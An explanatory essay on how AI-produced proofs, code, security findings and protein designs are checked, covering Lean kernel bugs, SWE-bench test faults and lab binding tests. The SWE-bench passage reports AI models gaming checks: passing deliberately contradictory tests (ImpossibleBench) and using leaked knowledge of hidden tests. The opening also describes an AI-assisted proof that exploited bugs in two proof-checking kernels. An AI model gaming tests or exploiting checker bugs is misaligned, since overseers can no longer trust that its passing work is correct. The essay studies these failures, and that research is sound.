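A good reason for using six kernels is that Lean's own kernel accepted an invalid proof in July 2026. Ramana Kumar had published the proof, an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture made with AI assistance, and its code contained no "sorry". The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd.

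According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's kernel was missing a check. In certain nested data type definitions, it dropped unused parameters without checking them. A malformed expression there could make the kernel accept a proof of "false", from which every statement follows. Kiran Gopinathan reported a minimal example on 28 July, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

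Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which did not have this bug but had a different one. The proof was constructed so that the old nanoda would accept the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. A producer that searches for proofs that pass both kernels does not need their errors to coincide by chance. The nanoda bug had become public shortly before. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

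The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the notes for the 21 August release, lists several more bugs that made it possible to derive "false" and that the developers had just fixed. OpenAI's internal models found one of them, and an OpenAI agent produced two working exploits. Nanoda caught both exploits but accepted a bogus proof that used another of the bugs.

The Lean developers responded by verifying a kernel, the program that checks proofs. Claude wrote this kernel, called con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a formal proof that every set of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which means that it cannot accept a proof of "false". In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) acknowledges that this guarantee still depends on the consistency of the set theory, on Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof, and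 on the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, which may have bugs. The developers therefore also had the algorithm translated into the programming language Rust, as a kernel called con-ron, and proved that the translation matches the original.

For an error in the Riemann proof to go unnoticed, several programs in different languages would now all have to miss it, and two of those programs come with such proofs. The risk is not zero, but it is much smaller than for an ordinary published proof. Improving the kernel to reduce that risk also improves the check on every other Lean proof, past and future.

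### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a guide to judging Lean code, particularly code written by an AI system. His four questions are whether the Lean statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, whether the code compiles, whether it actually proves that statement, and whether the proof gets through only because of a kernel bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions as their criteria for the Riemann hypothesis.

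Compiling a proof can take a lot of computing power but little insight. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Buzzard to look at the resulting 13 million lines of code, but his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the code until Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled.

To check that the code proves the right formal statement, a user can put the statement in a short file of its own and run a tool called comparator, which confirms that the long development proves exactly that. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) explains that this works even if the code abuses Lean's facilities for changing its own notation. The paper also reports that anyone who wants to know what the Carleson project proved has to read only 170 lines beyond what is in Mathlib, less than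 a hundredth of the whole.

No such tool checks whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles in Lean but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This fails because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This slip would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. The dangerous mistakes are those that make a statement easier to prove than the one intended. Rute mentions the simple trick of giving a theorem inconsistent assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. *ProofVMM* (2026) found another problem in an audit of Lean proofs. Lean's functions must return something for every input, so they return default values where the usual mathematical function is undefined, and a theorem may be true only because of those defaults.

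Even careful people can make a statement too weak. Thomas Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how densely equal spheres can fill space. His version bounded the density inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, but it let the constant c differ between packings, while the intended claim has a single c for all of them. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant".

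Buzzard's hardest example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, which fit into no family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully, and he thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

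That is evidence, but only against one kind of mistake. If a faulty definition left one of the sporadic groups off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But a definition loose enough to let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem weaker than intended and easier to prove.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its models. Buzzard reports that around 45% came with some Lean code. He counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper, and Buzzard has the impression that it published while some of the formalisations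 were unfinished.

A count of verified theorems can mislead in the same way. *ProofVMM* describes a contribution with 21 kernel-checked supporting theorems, but none of them was a step toward proving its main target, which remained unproved.

By 12 November OpenAI's authors had retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is consistent with the kernel catching such errors, but we can infer little from it about how many errors remain, because mathematicians probably had not read most of the 722 papers in five weeks. Buzzard had no reason to think that the papers with Lean code would fail his tests, but for many of them nobody had run the tests yet.

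Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured an earlier release of ten results, which OpenAI published on 1 August with complete Lean proofs. The proofs totalled 20.6 megabytes. People need to read only the statements, which OpenAI had put in separate files totalling 55.6 kilobytes, smaller by a factor of 379.

The saving in expert time was much smaller than that. The statement files contain 218 definitions of their own instead of relying on Mathlib's. A statement about the hardness of a lattice problem uses 40 local definitions, including its own version of NP. Someone who knows what NP means still has to check whether this version means the same thing. The one-line Riemann hypothesis was easy to vet because other people had already checked the definition of every term in it.

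One of the ten results, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, was in dispute within a day. The conjecture is about whether certain groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. A critic alleged that the groups in the counterexample lacked a property the conjecture requires. Others found an apparent error in the critique, and some asked language models to decide. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi could find no sign that a qualified specialist had read the 223-line statement and reported what it meant. OpenAI's records listed the release as "agent-reviewed".

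Kallel and El Louadi treat this as a case that machine checking cannot resolve, but they also report that the formal statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. If that is right and the kernel is sound, the groups have the property, because the kernel checked a proof that they do. A specialist would still need to examine the other 21 local definitions, but that is far less work than refereeing the whole argument.

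Their more general point is harder to answer. To check whether a formal statement S captures an informal question Q, a computer needs a formal version of Q to compare with S. Somebody then has to ask whether that version captures Q. This process can only end with a person judging that some piece of formal language means what people intend. The philosopher James Fetzer made a similar argument about software in 1988.

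People can judge once whether a formal statement matches the intended claim and then reuse that judgement, as Mathlib's reviewers do. Software can also narrow the task. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, which searches a Lean repository for the few theorems that might correspond to a claim in a paper and has a language model judge the match. Another approach is to derive consequences from a formal statement and check whether they are the expected ones. Both can expose a bad statement, but a person still has to decide which consequences to expect.

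### Translating prose into Lean

Many of the new formal proofs accompany a prose paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that Lean's acceptance of the formal proof does not verify the paper. They asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot returned a correct Lean proof based on the right factors. The theorem was true, and Lean's acceptance of the new proof did not reveal the error in the original.

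A model that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it can succeed by repairing an error in the written proof or by finding another route. No step in this process checks whether the result follows the written proof.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important proof. OpenAI announced on 8 September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). In one lemma, OpenAI's paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs five, and its proof uses a different infinite series. Elsewhere, the paper and the code bound the same quantity by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they object that the paper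 still needs ordinary peer review.

They also give a theoretical reason for pessimism, that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". In the construction behind this claim, a textbook lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂, …. For some particular e, it defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

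The algebra is trivial, but the remark only makes sense if the equation has no solution for some n. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, there is always a solution (x₁ = n, x₂ = 0), so no such n exists. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation gets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts it. A faithful translator would have to notice that the text is defective. With nine or more unknowns, no program can always decide whether n exists, even if it could solve the halting problem. More elaborate definitions increase the difficulty without limit.

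The theorem is correct but shows less than the slogan suggests. It applies only to a translator that must give a definite verdict on every text. Like Rice's theorem, it leaves room for one that translates most texts and declines the rest, and Bastounis and colleagues say that a trustworthy translator would have to decline sometimes. A human referee who came across that definition would face the same question, so the difficulty has little to do with translation. The referee would tell the author to prove that n exists, and once the author has done so, the translator can translate the proof.

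In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into 45,000 verified Lean declarations, relying mainly on AI models to judge whether the translations were faithful. Meta reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but a member of the Lean community who went through those formalisations found none without a fatal error.

### Refereeing a prose proof

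Whether a theorem is true is therefore a separate question from whether a particular prose argument proves it. Lean can settle the first if the theorem is stated correctly in Lean. The second still takes a referee, who has to follow each step, fill in what the author left out, and know the earlier results the argument relies on. This may take longer than producing the argument did. OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each of the October results, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). If a referee needed one working week per paper, refereeing all 722 would take one person about 15 years.

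Showing that a prose proof fails can be much quicker. The day Alpöge released his code, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models had pointed out problems within hours. A reader can reject a proof after finding one fatal error, but has to be satisfied with all 940 pages to accept it. Even a model that often finds real errors may miss the fatal one.

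Human refereeing also leaves gaps that mathematicians come to accept. GLL's *the future of mathematics* (2020) recounts how Buzzard raised a concern about a paper by Benedict Gross. Richard Taylor told him not to worry, because Taylor knew another argument that avoided Gross's work entirely. Until somebody writes that argument down, the certainty depends on one expert's memory. The same post expresses doubt that the mathematicians who first proved the classification of finite simple groups will live to see a full write-up.

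### Proofs that nobody has absorbed

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematics is reliable because of this human process, in which a theorem earns trust as many people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it over the years. They were arguing against formal verification of software, whose proofs are too long and dull for anyone to do this with them. By that standard, 17 million lines of Lean hardly count as a proof either.

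Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician writing on Proofs and Prompts, holds a milder version of this view. He believes theorems verified in Lean but considers that belief an appeal to authority, and says he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

This is a weak objection to relying on the theorem. Mathematicians have absorbed the statement, though not the Riemann proof itself, and many people have read, attacked and repaired the kernels. The social process that De Millo and colleagues described has moved from individual proofs to the tools that check them, where each improvement benefits every proof. Formal proofs also take less work than they did in 1979, when De Millo and colleagues thought it likely that almost no theorem would ever have a fully formal one. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) gives case studies in which adding a computer-checked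 proof to a paper took a manageable amount of work. Someone who needs a theorem only as a guarantee, for example that a program meets its specification, loses nothing if the proof is unreadable.

The objection is much stronger when the question is whether a proof matters. Mathematicians have wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely because they expect the ideas in it to be useful elsewhere, and the kernel's verdict doesn't contain those ideas. In a small example from *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), an expert spent a week reading an AI-written development that the kernel had already accepted, and found most of its intermediate results too narrow to reuse. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) fear that a rush to formalise everything would do lasting damage if people did it badly.

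People can absorb a machine's proof quickly when it is close to what they know. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the day of the announcement, five mathematicians published a shorter version that they had checked themselves. People are taking longer to absorb the Riemann proof. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it with the help of three AI systems, and by 22 November the draft had reached 265 pages. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but doesn't yet prove any of them outright.

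## How much does a passing test suite show about a program?

Programmers usually test their code and seldom prove anything about it. To test a program, they run it on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the ones they expect. A test suite is a collection of such tests that a computer can rerun after every change, often within minutes. A passing suite shows that the program behaves as expected on the inputs tried. It doesn't show how the program behaves on other inputs, or whether the programmer expected the right outputs.

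### A wrong function that passes its tests

Suppose a programmer needs a function that recognises leap years, and writes this:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Suppose a function tests for leap years by returning "true" when 4 divides the year exactly. It is correct for 2000, 2023, 2024 and 2026, so a test suite made of those four years passes. But a century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it, so the function is wrong for 1900 and 2100. Even a suite containing all 199 years from 1901 to 2099 would not reveal the error.

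A test for 1900 would expose the mistake, but a programmer who thought of that test would probably have written the function correctly. Whoever writes the tests needs much of the knowledge that went into the program, and someone who writes both can easily make the same mistake in both.

Random inputs make testing depend less on which cases the tester thinks of. If a program fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n random tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees 3,000 random tests pass can be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs drawn the same way. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion tests. The tester also needs the right answer for every random input. The leap-year function gives the wrong answer for 75 of the years from 1 to 9999, so testing 400 random years would probably expose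 the error, but only if the tester already had a correct list of leap years.

### Audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a benchmark of AI programming, shows that even experts find it hard to write good tests. Each task comes from a problem reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. It isn't shown the tests. Some tests failed before the human fix and should pass with the model's patch, and others check that the patch hasn't broken anything that used to work.

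In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, three per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct patch that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

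Those percentages come from tasks that a strong model kept failing, so they don't apply to the whole set. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, which means at least 16% of the 500 were faulty after three experts had vetted each one. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5% to 10%.

Most of these faults cause false rejections, which make a model look worse than it is. False acceptances were more common when OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, the harder benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 tasks broken, about a third of the benchmark, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could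 pass. AI agents doing a parallel review gave that label to only 4.1%.

Stronger tests can show how many incorrect patches passed a weaker test suite. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench tasks, and found 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 incorrect patches that had passed the original tests.

A pass is even weaker evidence if the producer knows something about the tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model drew on release notes from its training that named the parameter the hidden tests required. Models can also try to pass the tests instead of doing the task. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measured this by altering tests to contradict the written instructions, so that no solution that followed the instructions could pass. GPT-5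 passed 76% of the tasks in one such set.

### What maintainers would merge

Open-source maintainers decide whether to merge a patch into a project's main code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automated tests (METR, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026).

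The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged and accepted only 68% of them, so human review is evidently noisy too. METR adjusted for this by dividing the maintainers' acceptance rates by 68%. The adjusted rates still averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

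Not all of the rejected patches were wrong. Some were rejected for untidy code or for ignoring a project's conventions, which no one expects these tests to detect. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem, and those are false acceptances. The models also had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after hearing the objections. METR included no model newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so patches from current models may do better.

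### Proving that a program meets its specification

Formal verification covers every input because it requires a proof that the program meets its specification. No such proof is possible for the leap-year function, because it breaks the 400-year rule for the year 1900.

For a long time, proving a program correct took far too much work for most software. The classic case is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers announced a full proof in 2009. Designing and writing its 8,700 lines of C took about 2.2 person-years. The proof ran to some 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Checking seL4 to this standard therefore took between five and nine times as much work as producing it, although a computer can recheck the finished proof without repeating that work.

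AI models now do some of the proving. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write a program for each one and prove that the program met it. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically, but on only 27% in Lean. A year later Claude wrote the verified Lean kernel con-leche.

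Those programs were new, so their authors could write them with the proof in mind. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) covers existing cryptographic code written in Rust. The code is part of systems that produce short proofs that a computation ran correctly, and a bug in it can silently invalidate every one of those proofs. A tool translates the Rust into Lean. Engineers then write the specification, either by hand or by requiring the code to agree with a definition in a library of formal cryptography. People and AI provers write the proof, and the Lean kernel checks it and rejects it if it is invalid.

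A mistake in the translation from Rust to Lean could go undetected, because the kernel checks only the Lean version. Klaus and colleagues mention an independent analysis that found differences in meaning between some Rust programs and the output of Hax, one of the two translators they use. They kept to simple functions for which they consider Hax reliable.

The AI provers did well on case-by-case reasoning and simple arithmetic. The engineers still had to find loop invariants (statements that stay true each time a program goes round a loop) and guide the proofs of some algebraic identities. They also designed the specifications. Klaus and colleagues expect this division of labour to shift, and they acknowledge that their evidence is thin. It consists of two theorems that an AI prover completed and some informal experiments.

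### Is the specification as hard to write as the program?

Sceptics of formal verification sometimes object that a complete specification is just the program rewritten in another language, and is equally hard to get right. If so, verification would move the difficulty to the specification without reducing it.

One of the functions that Klaus and colleagues verified supports the objection. It is part of a cryptographic procedure that shrinks a problem over several rounds, and it calculates how much to shrink the problem in the next round. An AI prover called Aleph proved that the result never exceeds a set maximum. It also proved, but only for calls in which no further input is waiting to join, that the result never exceeds the distance left to the final size.

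Both theorems would also hold for a function that always returned 0, which would never shrink the problem. They rule out particular errors but don't show that the function works. A complete specification would state that the result is the smallest of three numbers: the maximum, the distance to the final size, and the distance to the next input, if there is one. That is close to a description of the code, and anyone who can write it can also write the function.

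Other programs are much easier to specify than to write. A sorting program must return the same items in ascending order, whatever method it uses. The top-level specification of seL4 took its developers about four person-months, a fraction of the time that design and coding took. Sometimes the specification already exists, as when AlphaEvolve produced a faster version of FlashAttention that only had to match the old version's output.

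The objection therefore holds when people can't describe the goal without describing the method. In payroll software, for example, most of the work is setting out the rules for every kind of employee, and the proof won't cover any rule that the specification omits. Language models don't seem to write specifications any more reliably than code. On VERINA, a 2025 benchmark of small Lean programming tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini produced correct code for 61% of the tasks, a correct and complete specification for 51%, and a successful proof for under 4%. Provers have improved a lot since then, so writing the specification is becoming the larger part of the work.

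### Showing that no flaw exists

The gap between tested and untested inputs matters most in security. Attackers look for inputs that make a program fail, so a low failure rate on random tests offers little protection. To call a program secure, a checker has to rule out every input that would let an attacker in.

AI models are now very good at finding individual flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on CyberGym, an academic benchmark, language models went from finding under 20% of vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But if a program has 20 flaws and a scanner has an independent 85% chance of finding each one, it will find all 20 only about 4% of the time. A second scan with the same model could well miss the same flaws.

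The scans have also shown how much testing leaves behind. Anthropic has been using Claude to search widely used open-source software, including the Linux kernel, the PostgreSQL database and the encryption library OpenSSL, all of which have had years of testing. The public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that Claude produced | 37,966 |
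| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reported findings include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, without a review by an outside firm.

Anthropic also publishes a ledger of individual findings that it has reported or plans to report. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) reports a count of its entries by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. The ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, and maintainers had received reports of 4,866 more. Anthropic had yet to report another 193, and the rest were duplicates or withdrawn. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) explains that the dashboard's figure of 629 is higher because it includes every reported flaw for which maintainers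 have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. By either count, maintainers had fixed only a small minority of the reported flaws.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats the backlog as a failure of the project. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings to its total, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is right that repair lags far behind discovery, but this comparison overstates the lag. The dashboard's count of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. More than half of the reports were also added to the ledger during those two months, so many maintainers had had little time to respond.

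The outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic calls human triage "the rate limiting step". Deciding whether a finding matters takes more than reproducing a crash. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, lists what a maintainer has to settle, including whether an attacker can reach the faulty component, whether the behaviour falls outside what the project promises to protect, and whether somebody has already reported it. Much of this depends on what the program is for, which the maintainers often know but haven't written down. Among findings that a maintainer had also rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers agreed with that level for only 51.3%.

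The confirmation rate of 94.2% is therefore less impressive than it looks. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers won't fix, and it covers only the findings that the firms reviewed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, confirmed only six of the 34 reports from Anthropic that he had assessed or published by early November, all of low severity. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities. One project can't give a rate for the whole programme, but Stenberg still had to sort those reports.

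After triage, somebody has to write and release a fix that doesn't break anything else. The outcome depends heavily on staffing. Anthropic reported in May that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, and that one Palo Alto Networks release had contained over five times the usual number of patches. In that same month, according to a dashboard notice quoted by Openwall (2026), open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws.

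The delay has become riskier because when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) therefore shortens the time between reporting a flaw and publishing it. From January 2027, maintainers will generally have 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, instead of 90. Models can help write the fixes, but maintainers still have to check those too. Even clearing the entire backlog would not show that the programs contain no other flaws.

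### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some open-ended systems produce new versions of themselves, so a faulty check can affect every later version. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that searches for improvements to its own code. It makes a change only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it achieves its goals. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that implementing such a machine was not feasible until powerful AI agents arrived.

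Proving that a change helps is difficult partly because the machine needs a formal definition of its utility and a formal description of the world it acts in. Nobody has either for an agent that fixes bugs in other people's software. By Rice's theorem, requiring a proof would also block some good changes.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with a benchmark. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the code that directs it. It picks an agent from the archive, and that agent edits its own code to produce a new one. The system runs the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive only if it can still edit code. An agent's score on these tasks influences how often it is picked. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench tasks rose from 20% to 50%.

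That is a large improvement, and no one has come close to it by proving each change. But it shows only that the later agents pass more of the tests that were run. Those tests came from the benchmark whose faults OpenAI later documented, and maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass them. Repeatedly selecting agents by score also optimises them to pass the tests, so a modification that helps an agent satisfy weak tests can spread through the archive as easily as one that makes it a better programmer.

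A benchmark score also measures an agent as it is now, while the value of a self-modification lies partly in the later modifications it makes possible. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that tries to account for this by judging an agent by its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. This measure is closer to what Schmidhuber wanted the proof to establish, but the system can only estimate it from the descendants it has already built and tested.

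## What does it take to find out whether a biological design works and is safe?

A new coding agent can be run on a benchmark as soon as it exists, but a new protein design is only a string of letters until somebody makes the protein. The protein's effects in a person also depend on thousands of other molecules that nobody can yet simulate together.

Many modern drugs are proteins that work by sticking to another protein, called the target. For example, some antibodies treat rheumatoid arthritis by sticking to TNFα, a protein that drives inflammation. A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a shape. To design a binder, a new protein that sticks to a target, a designer picks a patch on the target's surface, finds a shape that would fit against it, and chooses a chain of amino acids that should fold into that shape. AI systems can now do this in a day. A laboratory needs a few weeks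 to find out whether the design binds. Finding out whether it is a safe and effective medicine takes about ten more years.

### A day of design and a decade of checks

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how little work the design stage now needs. Anthropic gave its Claude models a 16,000-word protocol, the names of the targets and a budget for cloud computing. The models researched each target, chose where on it to bind, installed open-source design software and delivered 30 ranked designs per target, with no human input into any design decision. A campaign against one target lasted 24 hours and had a computing budget of $10,000, or about $330 per delivered design. Campaigns against 14 targets at once lasted 48 hours and had a budget of $50,000, or about $120 per design. These budgets covered the processors for the design software but not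 the cost of running Claude.

The table shows the checks a single protein must then pass to become a drug. The figures below the first row are rough because they vary widely with the disease and the molecule.

| Check | Typical time | Typical cost | What a pass can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed score | Seconds | About a cent | Whether the real molecule binds at all |
| Expression and binding | A few weeks | Hundreds of dollars | Other proteins it sticks to, and whether binding has any effect |
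| Function in cells | Weeks to months | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars | Effects on the rest of the body |
| Animal studies | One to two years | Millions of dollars | Differences between species |
| Human trials and approval | About ten years | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars | Rare harms and slow ones |

The work in the last row takes almost 4,000 times as long as the 24-hour campaign. Most of that time goes into checking, although one could count the testing as part of producing a medicine, since the campaign produces only a candidate. If one of the 30 designs would cure people, Claude produced it on the first day, and apart from adjustments along the way, the next ten years are spent finding out which one it was.

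### How well computed scores predict binding

Laboratories can't test every design that software proposes. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* (2023) describes generating about 2 million designs for each target, discarding 99% of them using calculations alone, and testing the remaining 20,000 or so.

The usual tool for this is a structure predictor such as AlphaFold 3. It takes the amino-acid chains of the design and the target, predicts how they fit together, and gives a confidence score for the contact between them. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) reports a median of 9.07 seconds per design for AlphaFold 3 and 1.61 seconds for a faster predictor, ESMFold2-Fast. At the faster speed, one processor could score 2 million designs in about 37 days.

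Researchers can measure how well these scores predict binding by using them to rank designs that a laboratory has already tested. They go down the ranking, and at each binder they record the share of designs so far that bind. The mean of those shares is the average precision. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets roughly the share of binders in the whole list. On a public set of 3,532 designs, of which 391 (11%) bound, Shanehsazzadeh reports 0.55 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.66 for a combination of three newer predictors.

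That is good enough to be useful for ranking, and Claude ordered its designs mainly by such a combined score. In the campaigns that covered most of the targets, 49% of its first choices bound, compared with 28% of all 30 designs.

The scores were much worse at identifying a target that none of the designs would bind. None of Claude's 90 designs bound to the bacterial maltose-binding protein, while 54 of 90 bound to VEGF-A, a growth factor that helps tumours build blood vessels. The median scores for the two targets were almost the same, at about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, so only laboratory tests revealed the failure. Among the designs that bound, higher scores were only weakly correlated with tighter binding (a correlation of 0.16).

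Using several predictors doesn't settle whether a design works either. *ProtDBench* (2026) found limited agreement among predictors about which designs bind, so accepting only the designs that pass all of them rejects many true binders. The right cutoff for a predictor's score is also unclear. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* reports one of its main confidence scores without a cutoff because the best cutoff depends on the data used to choose it.

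Designers also optimise against the check by searching for whatever scores well. *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) points out that confidence scores can serve as the reward in this search, and Claude put most of its designs through at least one round of computational improvement. After the campaigns, Shanehsazzadeh rescored the designs with ten predictors. The three that Claude had used for ranking reached an average precision of 0.52, compared with 0.31 expected by chance, while the other seven together reached 0.57. Claude had already discarded the designs that did badly on the first three, so those three had fewer differences left to distinguish.

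### Laboratory hit rates

To test binding, a laboratory makes the protein, fixes it to a sensor and washes the target over it at several concentrations. If the protein and target stick together, the signal rises and falls along a characteristic curve. Anthropic had two firms do this independently.

Making the protein, which biologists call expressing it, is itself a check on the design. One of the firms returned results for 1,296 designs and had failed to express 61 of them. Five of those 61 bound their target at the other firm, which grew its proteins in human cells, so a failure to express may be due to the method. A protein can also express well and then clump. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* describes this problem in designed proteins that bind the virus behind COVID-19, where tighter binding to the target can come with a tendency to stick to copies of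 the same protein.

The binding test is also occasionally wrong. The two firms agreed on 89% of the designs that both had measured. In one disputed case, a design seemed to bind its target at one firm, but the firm saw the same signal when it washed an unrelated protein over the design. Another target clumped under the conditions of the experiment, so the test produced no result for it and Anthropic had to set aside 120 designs.

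Of the remaining 1,320 designs, 354 bound, a hit rate of 27%. Claude found at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose language models had designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 worked out the shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. A partner company, Onava, tested 322 of the designs against five targets, and 35 (10.9%) bound. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the 35 bound to IL-17A and only one to TrkA.

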